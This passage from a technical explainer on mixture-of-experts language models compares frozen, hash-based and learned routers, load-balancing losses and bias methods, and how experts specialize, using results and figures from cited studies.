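Better training methods should hardly matter if adaptation makes the router's training unnecessary, but they should open up a gap if learned routers are weak. The balance loss opened a small gap in Mohamud's experiments, and a larger cosine router clearly outperformed a smaller one in Ternovtsii and Bilak's. Clark and colleagues also found that a well-tuned router trained by reinforcement learning could beat hashing.

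But Self-Routing and a learned router with a balance loss differed by only about 1% in perplexity, far less than either method gains over redrawn routing. Adaptation seems to explain most of the tie in small models with large experts, and weak training a little more. Neither Fan's nor Mohamud's group tested a frozen random router near the size of current models, where a 1% difference in perplexity would matter.

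### Letting the router learn, then freezing it

StableMoE, a method from Dai and colleagues, trains the router early on and then freezes it for the rest of training, to avoid wasting what the experts learn. If a particular occurrence of "bank" goes to expert 3 for most of training but to expert 5 at the end, the finished model runs only expert 5 on it, so much of what expert 3 learned from that example goes unused.

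The evidence for unstable routing is the share of BASE's token assignments that were still changing late in training. This measure records only when each token's assignment last changed, so a token that switches once between two equally good experts counts the same as one that switches constantly. It shows that assignments are unstable, but not how much harm this does.

StableMoE's first stage is ordinary learned routing with one active expert per token and a balance loss. The gate weight is a sigmoid of the expert's score, so it is always between 0 and 1. Training raises the score if the expert's output helps the prediction and lowers it otherwise.

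The small router that imitates the main one scores the experts using a separate vector of 50 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Because its input doesn't include the context, it can at best learn the main router's most common choice for each token. If the main router sends "bank" to expert 3 in 70% of cases and to expert 5 in the rest, the small router should pick expert 3.

In the second stage, the frozen small router selects the experts, but the gate weight still comes from the hidden state and continues to train, so how much an expert contributes can depend on context. DeepSeek-V4's hash layers similarly separate expert selection from weighting, but their table doesn't come from a learned router.

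To measure the benefit of freezing, Dai and colleagues tried it on two learned routers:

| Learned router | Perplexity if it keeps learning | Perplexity if frozen after 10% of training |
|---|---|---|
| BASE | 20.04 | 19.41 |
| StableMoE's own first stage | 19.48 | 19.28 |

Freezing helped in both cases, but it also changed the router's input from the hidden state to the token ID. Roller and colleagues had found that this change alone improved Switch, so the gains may not come entirely from stability. A further test partly separates the two effects. When the small router had access to context, through a convolutional network or a transformer with one or two layers, freezing it gave perplexities of 19.38 to 19.42. These are only slightly better than 19.48 and come from single runs. A three-layer transformer did worse, at 19.65.

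Freezing early worked best, with a perplexity of 19.28 when the first stage took 10% of training, 19.34 at 25% and 19.41 at 50%. Dai and colleagues suggest that a simple table is quick to learn, so the experts then benefit more from stability than from a better table. They didn't test a first stage shorter than 10%.

StableMoE also had the best average score in translation from nine languages into English, though its lead over BASE was small. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 30.32, compared with 30.16 for BASE, 29.94 for hashing and 29.70 for Switch.

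The position of the experts in the network mattered much more than the choice of router. The main models had a stack of three expert sublayers in the middle of the network. Spreading the three over different depths raised perplexity from 19.28 to 20.56, and putting the stack before the first transformer layer raised it to 22.82, only slightly better than the dense model's 23.02.

The result at the bottom of the network makes sense, because no attention has taken place yet. The experts receive only the token and its position, so they can do little more than improve the token's embedding. The result isn't evidence against DeepSeek-V4's early hash layers, since even the first of those comes after an attention layer.

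A router can also be frozen before the main model's training begins. As Ternovtsii and Bilak describe it, *Grouter* extracts the routing of a trained model and uses it as a frozen router for a new one, which learns faster than a model that trains its own router. The new model gets a learned division of tokens without having to adapt to a router that keeps changing.

### Selecting experts with older weights

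DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing is a milder way to stabilize a router when training goes wrong. While training V4, DeepSeek had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error. Returning to a copy of the model saved before the spike helped for a time, but the spikes came back. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the spikes consistently coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and the routing seemed to make those values worse.

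If the choice of experts lags ten steps behind the rest of the model, for example, the process works like this:

1. At step 990, the software loads the text that it will use for training at step 1,000.
2. It runs the current model on that text and stores the list of experts that the routers select.
3. At step 1,000, the model processes the text with its newest parameters but uses the stored list of experts.

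Changes to the model between steps 990 and 1,000 therefore can't affect which experts run at step 1,000. DeepSeek says this breaks a "vicious cycle". The cycle might begin when a bad update distorts the hidden states, which sends tokens to experts that weren't trained on similar inputs. Their extreme outputs then make the next update worse. With a lag, tokens keep going to the experts that would have received them before the bad update, and the model has a few steps to recover.

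Running the model an extra time to select the experts makes training about 20% slower while the mode is active. To keep the total slowdown small, DeepSeek uses the mode only for a limited period after a spike, once the software has gone back to a slightly earlier point in training. The company says the overall slowdown was negligible and the model's quality didn't suffer.

DeepSeek gives no figures comparing runs with and without the method. It also capped some of the numbers inside the experts at 10 throughout training to limit extreme values directly, and it credits both measures with making training stable. It is therefore unclear how much the lag contributed. The lag can only have had an effect through the layers with learned routers, because in the three hash layers old and new parameters select the same experts.

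## How evenly each method spreads the work

Two models with different routing rules can predict text equally well and still differ in how evenly they use their experts. Evenness affects how fast a model runs and, in some models, how much it learns.

### Balance over a corpus, a batch and a sequence

An expert's load is its share of the tokens, so it depends on which tokens you count. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. Experts 0 and 1 split all English text equally, and experts 2 and 3 split all computer code equally. Over a corpus that is half English and half code, each expert has 25% of the load. A batch, the set of texts that the hardware processes together, is balanced if it has the same mixture. But a single sequence of English or code uses only two experts, and so does a batch that contains only code. Xu and colleagues note that single inputs can concentrate on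 a few experts while the total loads stay even.

Balance over the corpus matters because an expert that receives few tokens gets little training. Uneven loads within a batch also slow the model down. Large models usually spread each layer's experts over several GPUs, and the layer finishes only when the busiest GPU does.

In *ISER-MoE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight GPUs and found that one layer took about 513 + 1,051R microseconds, where R is the busiest GPU's load divided by the average load. With perfect balance, R is 1 and the formula gives 1,564 microseconds. When the model read grade-school maths problems, R averaged 1.69, for which the formula gives 2,289 microseconds, or 46% more.

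When a GPU holds many experts, some of the differences in their workloads average out. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes balance among experts from balance among devices. The averaging weakens as the same experts are spread over more GPUs. Peng and colleagues found that, in batches of mixed text, R rose from 1.20 with four GPUs to 2.24 with 24.

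### Two measures

The maximum load is the busiest expert's share, often divided by the fair share that it would have under perfect balance. Normalized entropy takes all the experts into account:

H = −Σᵢ fᵢ ln fᵢ / ln N

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of all assignments. H is 1 if the N experts have equal shares and 0 if one expert gets every assignment. For shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the sum is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives H = 0.92.

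| Shares of four experts | Normalized entropy | Busiest expert, relative to fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The two middle rows have different entropies, but with one expert per GPU they would run equally slowly. Entropy is more useful for seeing whether a layer underuses some of its experts, and maximum load is more useful for estimating the wait for the busiest GPU.

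### How evenly a table can divide the tokens

Roller and colleagues built their balanced hash table with a greedy method. They counted how often each token occurs in the training text, then went through the tokens from most to least frequent, assigning each one to the expert with the smallest load so far.

Suppose a text contains six distinct words: "the" (40%), "of" (20%), "a" (15%), "bank" (10%), "river" (10%) and "flooded" (5%). With four experts, the first four words each go to an empty expert. "River" joins "bank", which had the smallest load, and "flooded" joins "a". The final loads are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%.

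A table has to send every "the" to the same expert, so no table can bring an expert's load below the frequency of its most common token. With 64 experts, the fair share is 1/64, or 1.6%. If one token makes up 5% of the text, its expert receives at least 5%, or 3.2 times the fair share. Roller and colleagues' greedy table spread the load much more evenly than a random one, but some tokens were too common for perfect balance.

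Running more experts per token doesn't remove the limit if the number of experts grows in proportion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects 6 of 384 experts for each token, so an expert's fair share is again 1/64 of the text. If one token makes up 5% of the text, each of its six experts receives that 5%, which is still 3.2 times the fair share. In general, each of a token's experts receives at least pN/k times its fair share, where p is the token's frequency, N the number of experts and k the number selected.

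The delay this causes depends on where the experts are. Suppose eight GPUs each hold 48 of the 384 experts, and all other tokens are spread evenly over the remaining experts. If the six busy experts are on six different GPUs, the busiest GPU has only 1.2% more work than average. If all six are on the same GPU, that GPU has 24% more. Engineers can avoid grouping them this way, because they can see from the table which experts will be busy.

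Using a different table in each layer doesn't improve speed, since "the" is equally common in every layer and each layer has to finish before the next can start. A table indexed by pairs of tokens would divide "the" among several experts, but in Roller's tests it raised perplexity by about a point.

### When the text changes

A greedy table is balanced for the text whose word counts were used to build it. In a different text, "bank" might make up 30% of the words, "river" 25%, "the" 20%, "of" and "a" 10% each, and "flooded" 5%. The table above sends both "bank" and "river" to the same expert, which would receive 55% of the words. A table built for the new text could keep the largest share for any expert at 30%, but replacing the table after training would send words to experts that were not trained on them.

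The same thing can happen when a model trained mostly on English prose reads code, with its many brackets and indents, or a language with different common words. Including code and other languages in the original counts balances the work for the average mixture, but not for each kind of text.

A learned router also stops adapting when training ends, though it can still send occurrences of the same word to different experts. In practice, it spreads work unevenly too. *TopoEP* (2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts per layer, on maths and code. In most layers, a few experts received several times their fair share of the work, and the busiest experts changed from one small batch to the next. *CRAFT* (2026) traces such imbalance in learned routing to word frequencies, which also cause imbalance in a hash table.

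DeepSeek-V4-Pro's load balance also varied with the text. With eight GPUs, Peng and colleagues measured an R between 1.40 and 1.45 for four kinds of text, including code written by agents, but 1.69 for the maths problems and 2.00 for random tokens. Any two kinds of text also shared at most one of their five most uneven layers. Because 58 of the model's 61 layers use learned routing, these averages don't show whether a change of text makes the load more uneven with hash tables than with learned routing.

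### Penalizing uneven use

Most learned routers need help to stay balanced during training. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the usual balance loss:

L = N Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

In this formula, fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that its softmax gives that expert. If every fᵢ and pᵢ equals 1/N, L is 1. If every token goes to one expert with a probability close to 1, L is close to N.

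The shares fᵢ are counts and provide no gradient, so training treats them as constants and changes only the probabilities. Take one token among T, to which the router gives probabilities qᵢ. Raising its score for expert i raises qᵢ at the rate qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) and lowers each other probability qⱼ at the rate qᵢqⱼ. Multiplying each change by the corresponding load and adding them up gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = (N/T) qᵢ (fᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼqⱼ)

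The sum on the right is the average load, weighted by this token's probabilities. Training lowers the scores of experts whose load is above this average and raises the scores of the others.

For example, suppose the loads are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the token's probabilities are the same. The weighted average is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Without the factor N/T, the gradients are 0.04, 0, −0.02 and −0.02, so the first expert's score falls and the last two rise. The balance loss raises the fourth expert's score no more than the third's, even though the fourth has half the load, because each gradient is multiplied by the expert's own probability. For the same reason, the loss barely raises the score of an expert whose probability is close to zero.

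The drawback is that this gradient does not take into account which expert predicts the text best. Training adds L to the prediction loss with a small weight, and too large a weight can interfere with learning. In Roller's experiments, Switch performed fairly similarly across a range of weights, with perplexities between 23.65 and 23.68 for weights from 0.05 to 0.5, and 23.95 for a weight of 0.01.

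Which tokens the loss counts also matters. Training software often computes the loss separately on each GPU, over only a few sequences, so if those sequences are code, the loss penalizes the router for preferring experts that are good at code. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the counts across GPUs. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 8.167 with counts over four sequences to 8.038 with counts over 512. Counting randomly chosen tokens, with no more tokens than in the small batches, gave 8.041, so the benefit came from more varied text rather than from more tokens.

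Looser balance made training slower. Qiu and colleagues timed a model with 43 billion parameters:

| Sequences in the balance count | Perplexity | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.862 | 1.55 |
| 128, with a running count | 5.779 | 1.64 |
| The same, plus a weak loss over 8 | 5.795 | 1.59 |

Step time rose 5.8%, mostly because individual GPUs had less even loads. Adding a weak loss over small batches recovered about half of that time and lost only a fifth of the perplexity improvement.

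### Adjusting the selection without a loss

DeepSeek's alternative avoids the extra gradient. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, add a number bᵢ, called a bias, to each expert's score when selecting experts. The gate weights still come from the original scores. After each batch, the software updates every bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

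After each batch, an expert with too many tokens becomes slightly harder to select, and one with too few becomes slightly easier to select. Suppose a token's scores are 0.62 for an overloaded expert and 0.60 for an underloaded one, and the adjustment to each expert, u, is 0.001 per batch. The gap closes by 0.002 per batch, so the two are tied after 10 batches and the underloaded expert is ahead after 11.

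Wang and colleagues compared the biases with a balance loss in models that select 6 of 64 experts. In the one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert had 1.72 times the average load with the loss and 1.04 times with the biases, while perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50. In the three-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.04 and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. When the router computed its scores with a softmax instead of a sigmoid, perplexity was nearly the same with either method (9.604 and 9.599), so the evidence for biases is stronger on balance than on quality.

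Those load figures cover a whole validation set. The load in a single batch can be less even because the biases are based on past batches. Setting u to 0.0001 made the biases adapt too slowly early in training, and setting it to 0.01 made them fluctuate later. The method also needs counts from varied text. In Qiu's experiments, its perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when the counts covered 512 sequences instead of four.

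*DeepSeek-V4* sets the update speed for the biases to 0.001. It also adds a balance loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within individual sequences. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar weak loss, so the common description of DeepSeek's method as "loss-free" is not quite accurate. The biases have no effect in V4's three hash layers, because the table selects the experts there.

### Requiring equal loads

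BASE guarantees equal loads during training, but it sends some tokens to an expert other than their highest-scoring one and needs extra computation and communication. After training, the loads can be uneven.

Expert-choice routing, in which the experts select the tokens, makes the loads exactly equal. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, each expert takes an eighth of the tokens. But the experts' selection can depend on later tokens, which leaks information about the tokens the model is supposed to predict.

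Wang and colleagues calculate that the assignments in the example can reveal more than 2 × log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits per token in each layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. The leak also appeared in practice. When experts chose from groups of 512 tokens, the training loss was about 10% lower than normal, and shuffling the tokens between groups removed the effect.

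Mohamud and colleagues got a slightly lower loss with expert choice (2.818) than with a balance loss (2.821). Given the leak, this difference is weak evidence of better routing. A model generating text can't use expert choice in the same way, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

### Why balance matters more in some models

Switch depended heavily on its balance loss in Roller's experiments. Without one, it scored 24.80, barely better than the dense model's 24.90. With the best weight on the loss, it scored 23.65, so uneven routing had removed over 90% of the benefit of having experts. But when Fan and colleagues routed whole sequences, the balance loss made almost no difference. Perplexity was 10.674 without it and 10.667 with it, even though the early and late layers of the model trained without it had collapsed onto a few experts.

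Collapse could harm Switch much more than Fan's model. Fan's model ran two of its four experts. If every layer always used the same two, the model would be roughly equivalent to the compute-matched dense model, which scored 10.831. Even total collapse should therefore worsen the score by only about 0.16 points, and most of the collapse was limited to certain layers. Some experts also recovered during training. Switch ran one of 64 experts and had only one expert layer, so no other expert layer could make up for a collapse there.

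Fan's group also set no limit on the number of tokens per expert, so uneven loads never caused tokens to skip a layer, which could happen in Clark's training runs.

The models that Mohamud and colleagues trained fall between these cases, with two of eight experts active in each of twelve layers. They measured the loads without any balance loss, and the figures are averages over the layers:

| Router | Normalized entropy | Share of the busiest expert |
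|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.617 | 45.3% |
| Frozen random | 0.648 | 44.9% |
| Self-Routing | 0.724 | 37.7% |

With eight experts, an even share would be 12.5%. If one expert had 45.3% and the other seven shared the rest equally, entropy would be 0.84. The learned router's entropy is far lower, at 0.617, so it must also have sent little work to several of the others. Even so, all three models predicted text about equally well. In a related model, adding a balance loss to the learned router improved perplexity by about 2%, a far smaller benefit than Switch got from balancing.

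Freezing the router doesn't produce an even load, probably because hidden states have a lot in common, especially in early layers. If one of the router's random columns points in the direction they share, its expert gets a high score on most tokens. Mohamud and colleagues similarly suggest that early hidden states are too alike for varied routing, since all three methods came close to using only two experts in the first two layers.

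An even load isn't enough for good predictions. In Fan's experiments, redrawn random routing spread the work evenly but lost nearly all the benefit of having experts.

### Knowing the routes in advance

A hash table needs only token IDs, so software can plan the work of a hash layer before the model reaches it. A learned router can't select experts until the attention part of the same layer has finished. The hash lookup takes little computation, and according to FlashInfer, that amount doesn't grow with the number of experts.

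During training, the software could count each expert's tokens many batches ahead and group texts to even out the loads. When a finished model reads a prompt, the software could copy busy experts to idle GPUs before the hash layer starts. The advantage is smaller when the model generates text, because it has to choose each new token before the software can look up that token's route. In every case, the software can't send hidden states to the experts until the model has computed them.

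DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing makes learned routes available early too, but only at the price of an extra run of the model.

Timing is tight for a learned router in the system built by Peng and colleagues, which copies busy experts to other GPUs at every layer after the router has made its selection. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 37 megabytes, and sending one takes about 41 microseconds at the connection's full speed. The copying runs alongside the shared expert, which needs no routing and takes about 217 microseconds in their hardware model. At the speeds they measured on slightly older GPUs, four copies took 330 to 898 microseconds, too long to finish within that time. In a hash layer, the copying could start earlier.

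Better balance improves performance. Copying experts made prompt reading 17.4% faster on maths problems and 7.2% faster on prompts for agents. Perfectly balanced routing would have given gains of 13.5% and 6.0%. The copies probably did better because they also let more tokens stay on their own GPU. In a complete system that also generated text, output rose by only 1.4% to 1.9%.

LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* tests two lower-overhead methods in SGLang, a program for running language models. Waterfill gives more of the shared expert's work to GPUs that have less to do. It made DeepSeek-V4-Flash 3.3% to 4.9% faster, and it works with both hash and learned layers. It assigns the shared expert's work after the other experts have been selected, so the gain comes from better balance, not from knowing the routes early.

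Tests of LPLB, the other method, give a rough estimate of how much time a model could save by knowing each token's experts early. LPLB counts the tokens for each expert across all GPUs, then calculates how to divide them among copies of the busy experts. LMSYS ran it on DeepSeek-V3 without any copies, so it had nothing to improve, and the counting and calculation made the model 1.0% to 1.6% slower. With hash routing, the software could do this work before the layer starts. V4 would avoid only part of that slowdown, because only its first three layers use a hash table.

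## What experts specialize in under each method

An even load doesn't make the experts in a layer different from one another. If they all learned the same function, the loads could still be even, but the extra experts would add nothing.

Routing specialization means that an expert receives a different mix of tokens from the others, while functional specialization means that it processes its tokens differently than the other experts would.

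Suppose a hash table sends "river" and "bank" to expert 0, and "savings" and "closed" to expert 1. The experts have no tokens in common, so their routing specialization is complete. But if training gave both experts the same weights, you could swap them without changing any predictions, and their functional specialization would be zero. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which studies models trained repeatedly on the same text, makes the same point about learned routers, whose experts may learn similar functions even when their sets of tokens are entirely separate.

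Conversely, an expert might receive words from every subject, like the other experts, but always raise the probability of the same few continuations.

### How to measure each kind

Researchers measure routing specialization by labeling tokens and checking how well the labels match the routes. Smithline and Mascioli did this for the task of adding 7 to three-digit numbers, where some digits need 7 added and others need 1. They used normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the expert and the label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It averaged 0.28 over five runs, compared with 0.0008 for random routing. The runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.20. In the run with the clearest specialization, one expert received 88% of the digits that needed 7 added.

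To test for functional specialization, researchers have to intervene in the model. When Smithline and Mascioli removed the expert that handled most of the add-7 digits, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on those digits but by only 6 points on the add-1 digits.

A large drop doesn't prove that an expert is unique, because predictions would get worse for tokens that lost their only expert even if all the experts were identical. A stricter test blocks the expert, so the router has to choose a replacement. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports both tests on a model with single-neuron experts and learned routing. After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", erasing one expert's weights cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. In a separate test, blocking an expert associated with places lowered the probability of place words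 by 23%, even though other experts were available. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but that is a weak control because each layer uses at most 12 of its 1,024 experts on a token, so the random expert would rarely have run anyway.

*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) randomly reassigned the experts in every layer of a model that restricts the paths tokens take through its layers. Perplexity rose by 237%, so the experts were far from interchangeable. Reassignment degraded an ordinary model much more, even though that model had spread its tokens over a wider range of experts. Concentrated routing therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more dependent on which expert does what.

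Functional specialization also depends on the training data, so it can differ considerably between models with the same routing rule. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* measured how much the loss rose when one expert was missing. Training on the same text 32 times instead of once made this rise 1.1 times as large in small models with 16 experts and 2.3 times as large in those with 128. Dropout reduced the rise.

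### Words, grammar and topics

Early studies of learned routers mostly counted which words went to which expert. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes results for ST-MoE, a 2022 Google model, in which some experts were much more specialized than others. The French company Mistral compared routes in its 2024 model, Mixtral, across sources such as scientific papers and computer code. It found little difference by topic and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. OpenMoE, an open model from the same year, also seemed to route mainly by token and syntax. But the OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE papers reported experts that specialized in broad domains.

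Part of the disagreement may come from whether the router assigns whole sequences or individual tokens to experts. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) says that sequence-level routers tend to group text by topic, while token-level routers make finer distinctions, often related to parts of speech. This difference is partly built in, since a router that makes one choice per sequence can't send the nouns and verbs in it to different experts.

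*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that most experts perform narrow tasks, and that neither topic nor syntax describes them well. The study collected the passages in which each expert changed the hidden state most, and a language model used them to describe the expert's role in one sentence. Another model then used that description to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. In selected layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most experts scored above 0.8 on F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Always answering "active" would have scored 0.67.

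The descriptions are often very specific. One expert responds to chemical endings such as "-amine" and helps complete rare terms. Another responds to "and" in phrases like "boots and the like", and a third closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

To check the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write new sentences meant to activate each of 30 OLMoE experts, then reviewed the sentences by hand. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the expert was selected. In sentences written for other experts, the target expert was absent 80% of the time. That isn't strong evidence either, because an average OLMoE expert is absent from 87.5% of tokens. The descriptions seem useful, but this test doesn't show that the experts do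 only what the descriptions say.

### How the pattern changes with depth

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, experts in early layers tend to deal with word pieces, those in middle layers with grammar, those in deeper layers with subject knowledge and those in late layers with formatting. The order is loose, because the paper's example of a subject expert, which handles patents and legal text, is in layer 4 of a 16-layer model. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports a similar progression in a 559-million-parameter model, from spelling and word pieces in the first layer to tense and abstract meaning in the fourth. A conventional linear router trained the same way grouped words by meaning about as well as the paper's own design.

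In the early layers, a router that sorted tokens by frequency could appear to sort them by grammar, because function words such as "the" and "of" are also very common. *Geometric Routing* compared function words with other common words, such as "time" and "city". Grammar explained the grouping better than frequency in all eight layers, and its advantage tended to grow with depth. The paper calls this a shift from frequency to syntax, although by its own measure syntax was already ahead in the first layer.

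The claim that late experts perform narrow tasks rests partly on a comparison of broad and fine categories. *The Expert Strikes Back* divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's preferred output words differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the score was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some of that gap is automatic, because merging clusters can hide differences but can't create them. The gap also widens in late layers, which is better evidence because the same clusters are used in every layer.

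### Several unrelated roles per expert

Lasy and colleagues question whether an expert has a single role. A layer has far fewer experts than text has fine-grained subjects and patterns, so each expert has to handle many of them. These could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or unrelated.

To find out what each expert specializes in, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a hidden state with a few active features out of tens of thousands. Each feature ideally corresponds to something recognizable, such as words for injuries. For each expert, the researchers selected the 20 features that most strongly favoured sending a token to it. They had a language model describe each feature, then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

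An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if the expert had one coherent role, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were selected at random. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. By this measure, learned routing is only about a third of the way from a random grouping to a single theme.

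One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and mathematical notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. These inputs have neither a topic nor syntax in common.

The paper suggests that a router might learn such mixtures because injuries and diodes rarely occur in the same context, so one expert can learn to handle both with little interference. It also suggests that the balance loss may contribute, because it discourages grouping by subject when it is calculated over only a few sequences. The second reason may not apply to OLMoE if its software counts tokens across the full batch, because four million tokens should cover many subjects.

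*RouterInterp* then used 45 features per expert to write longer descriptions that list several roles. When a language model used these descriptions to predict when an expert would run, it scored an F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for the method from *The Expert Strikes Back*. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. These scores are lower than the 0.8 above partly because the expert was active in only 15% of the test passages, so always answering "active" would score 0.26. Even so, the descriptions leave much of the routing in gpt-oss-20b unexplained.

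There is evidence that some experts matter especially for one subject or behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts, and in which disabling a few experts switched refusals of harmful requests on or off. They argue that these results show that an expert contributes to a subject or behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. For example, an expert that often runs on Spanish may still run mostly on other text.

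Smaller experts don't necessarily have clearer specialties. In the model from *Geometric Routing*, where each expert is a single neuron, the researchers judged only about 15% of the 8,192 experts to have one clear theme and 65% to be moderately mixed.

### When the right division is known

It is hard to say how specialized experts should be without knowing the best way to divide the text. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used text for which a good division is easy to guess. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The main model had one layer with 32 experts, four of them active per token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

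They measured routing specialization by purity:

purity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₐ sᵢₐ

Here sᵢₐ is the share of expert i's tokens that come from language a. If an expert receives 70% Thai, 20% Hindi and 10% Arabic, it contributes 0.7 to the average. If every expert receives equal shares of the eight languages, purity is 0.125.

Sending every token to the experts for its language gave a higher loss than fully learned routing. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages, so routing them by language makes several experts learn the same thing. Falke and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to identify the tokens most typical of one language. They sent these tokens, about half of the total, to the experts for that language and let a learned router handle the rest. This hybrid had a lower loss than any of the learned routers they tested. It is the best rule they tried rather than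 the upper bound they call it, since another way of dividing the tokens might do better.

They then compared 98 ways of balancing learned routers. When the balance loss covered a single sequence, evening out the load made the experts less pure, because it spread even a single German article over all 32 experts. Counting tokens over up to 64 sequences largely removed this conflict. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less. Purity and even load together predicted the model's loss well, so routing specialization seems to help the model in this setting.

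The result reversed when each expert could process only a limited number of tokens. The models then did best with strong balancing over a few sequences, because specialized experts received more tokens than they could process and skipped too many of them.

In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, counting expert load over more sequences again lowered the loss. The load was equally even each time, and the biggest improvements were on maths and scientific papers. The text had no known division to compare the routes with, so the claim that specialization caused the improvement is an inference. When the small models were trained on ordinary text, differences in their loss did not show which balancing methods were better. Small comparisons of fixed and learned routing on ordinary text could also miss the benefits of specialization.

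Falke's team did not test a token-ID hash. A random table would give each expert tokens from all eight languages, so purity should be close to 0.125. But because the languages use different scripts, a designer could get high purity by grouping token IDs by script. It is uncertain whether this would perform better than a random table, since grouping similar tokens hurt performance in Roller and colleagues' experiments.

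### Whether other experts would have done better

A router could send each kind of token to a consistent set of experts and still choose the wrong ones. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this by changing the choice in finished models. Their main experiment used solutions to difficult maths problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written and that were known to be correct. For each token, the test had four steps:

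1. Record the eight experts that the last layer's router selects, and the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.
2. Draw 32 other sets of eight experts from the 32 with the highest router scores.
3. Run the layer with each of these sets, leaving everything else in the model unchanged.
4. Compare the probabilities that the different sets give to the actual next token.

The researchers grouped tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets:

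| Average probability under other sets | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Up to 50% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On easy tokens, almost any of the sets of experts worked well enough. On the hardest tokens, the best set raised the probability of the right token by 20.4 percentage points, but the router almost never selected it. The last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE showed the same pattern, with gaps of 12 to 25 points on hard tokens. In Qwen3's first layer, the gap was 11.4 points.

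These gaps exaggerate what a better router could achieve. Choosing the best of 33 sets after seeing the right answer always looks good, even if the sets differ mostly by luck. This selection resembles the oracle that Roller and colleagues built from the next token. Yoon and colleagues also point out that the model may have chosen some of the actual tokens by luck.

On hard tokens, the router's set comes first less often than the 3% expected from a random choice among 33, but this doesn't necessarily mean the router is worse than chance. The alternatives are random variations on the router's ranking, so its set may lie near the middle of them, with the best and worst results at the edges. Consistent with this, the router's set gave about the same probability as the average alternative and was among the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

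To see whether a router could learn to choose the better sets of experts, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS then solved slightly more competition problems within a given number of attempts. But the router still chose the best set on only 1.9% of hard tokens, up from 0.6%, and the gap between its set and the best one did not shrink.

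The results suggest that experts differ in function on hard tokens, where the differences matter most, but that router scores are a poor guide to those differences. This fits the way routers learn, since training never compares the selected experts with those that didn't run. The results do not show that a hash table could do equally well on hard tokens. All the alternatives came from the 32 highest-scoring experts out of 128, so the router had already excluded three-quarters of the layer's experts, any of which a random table could select.

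### What hash and frozen experts learn

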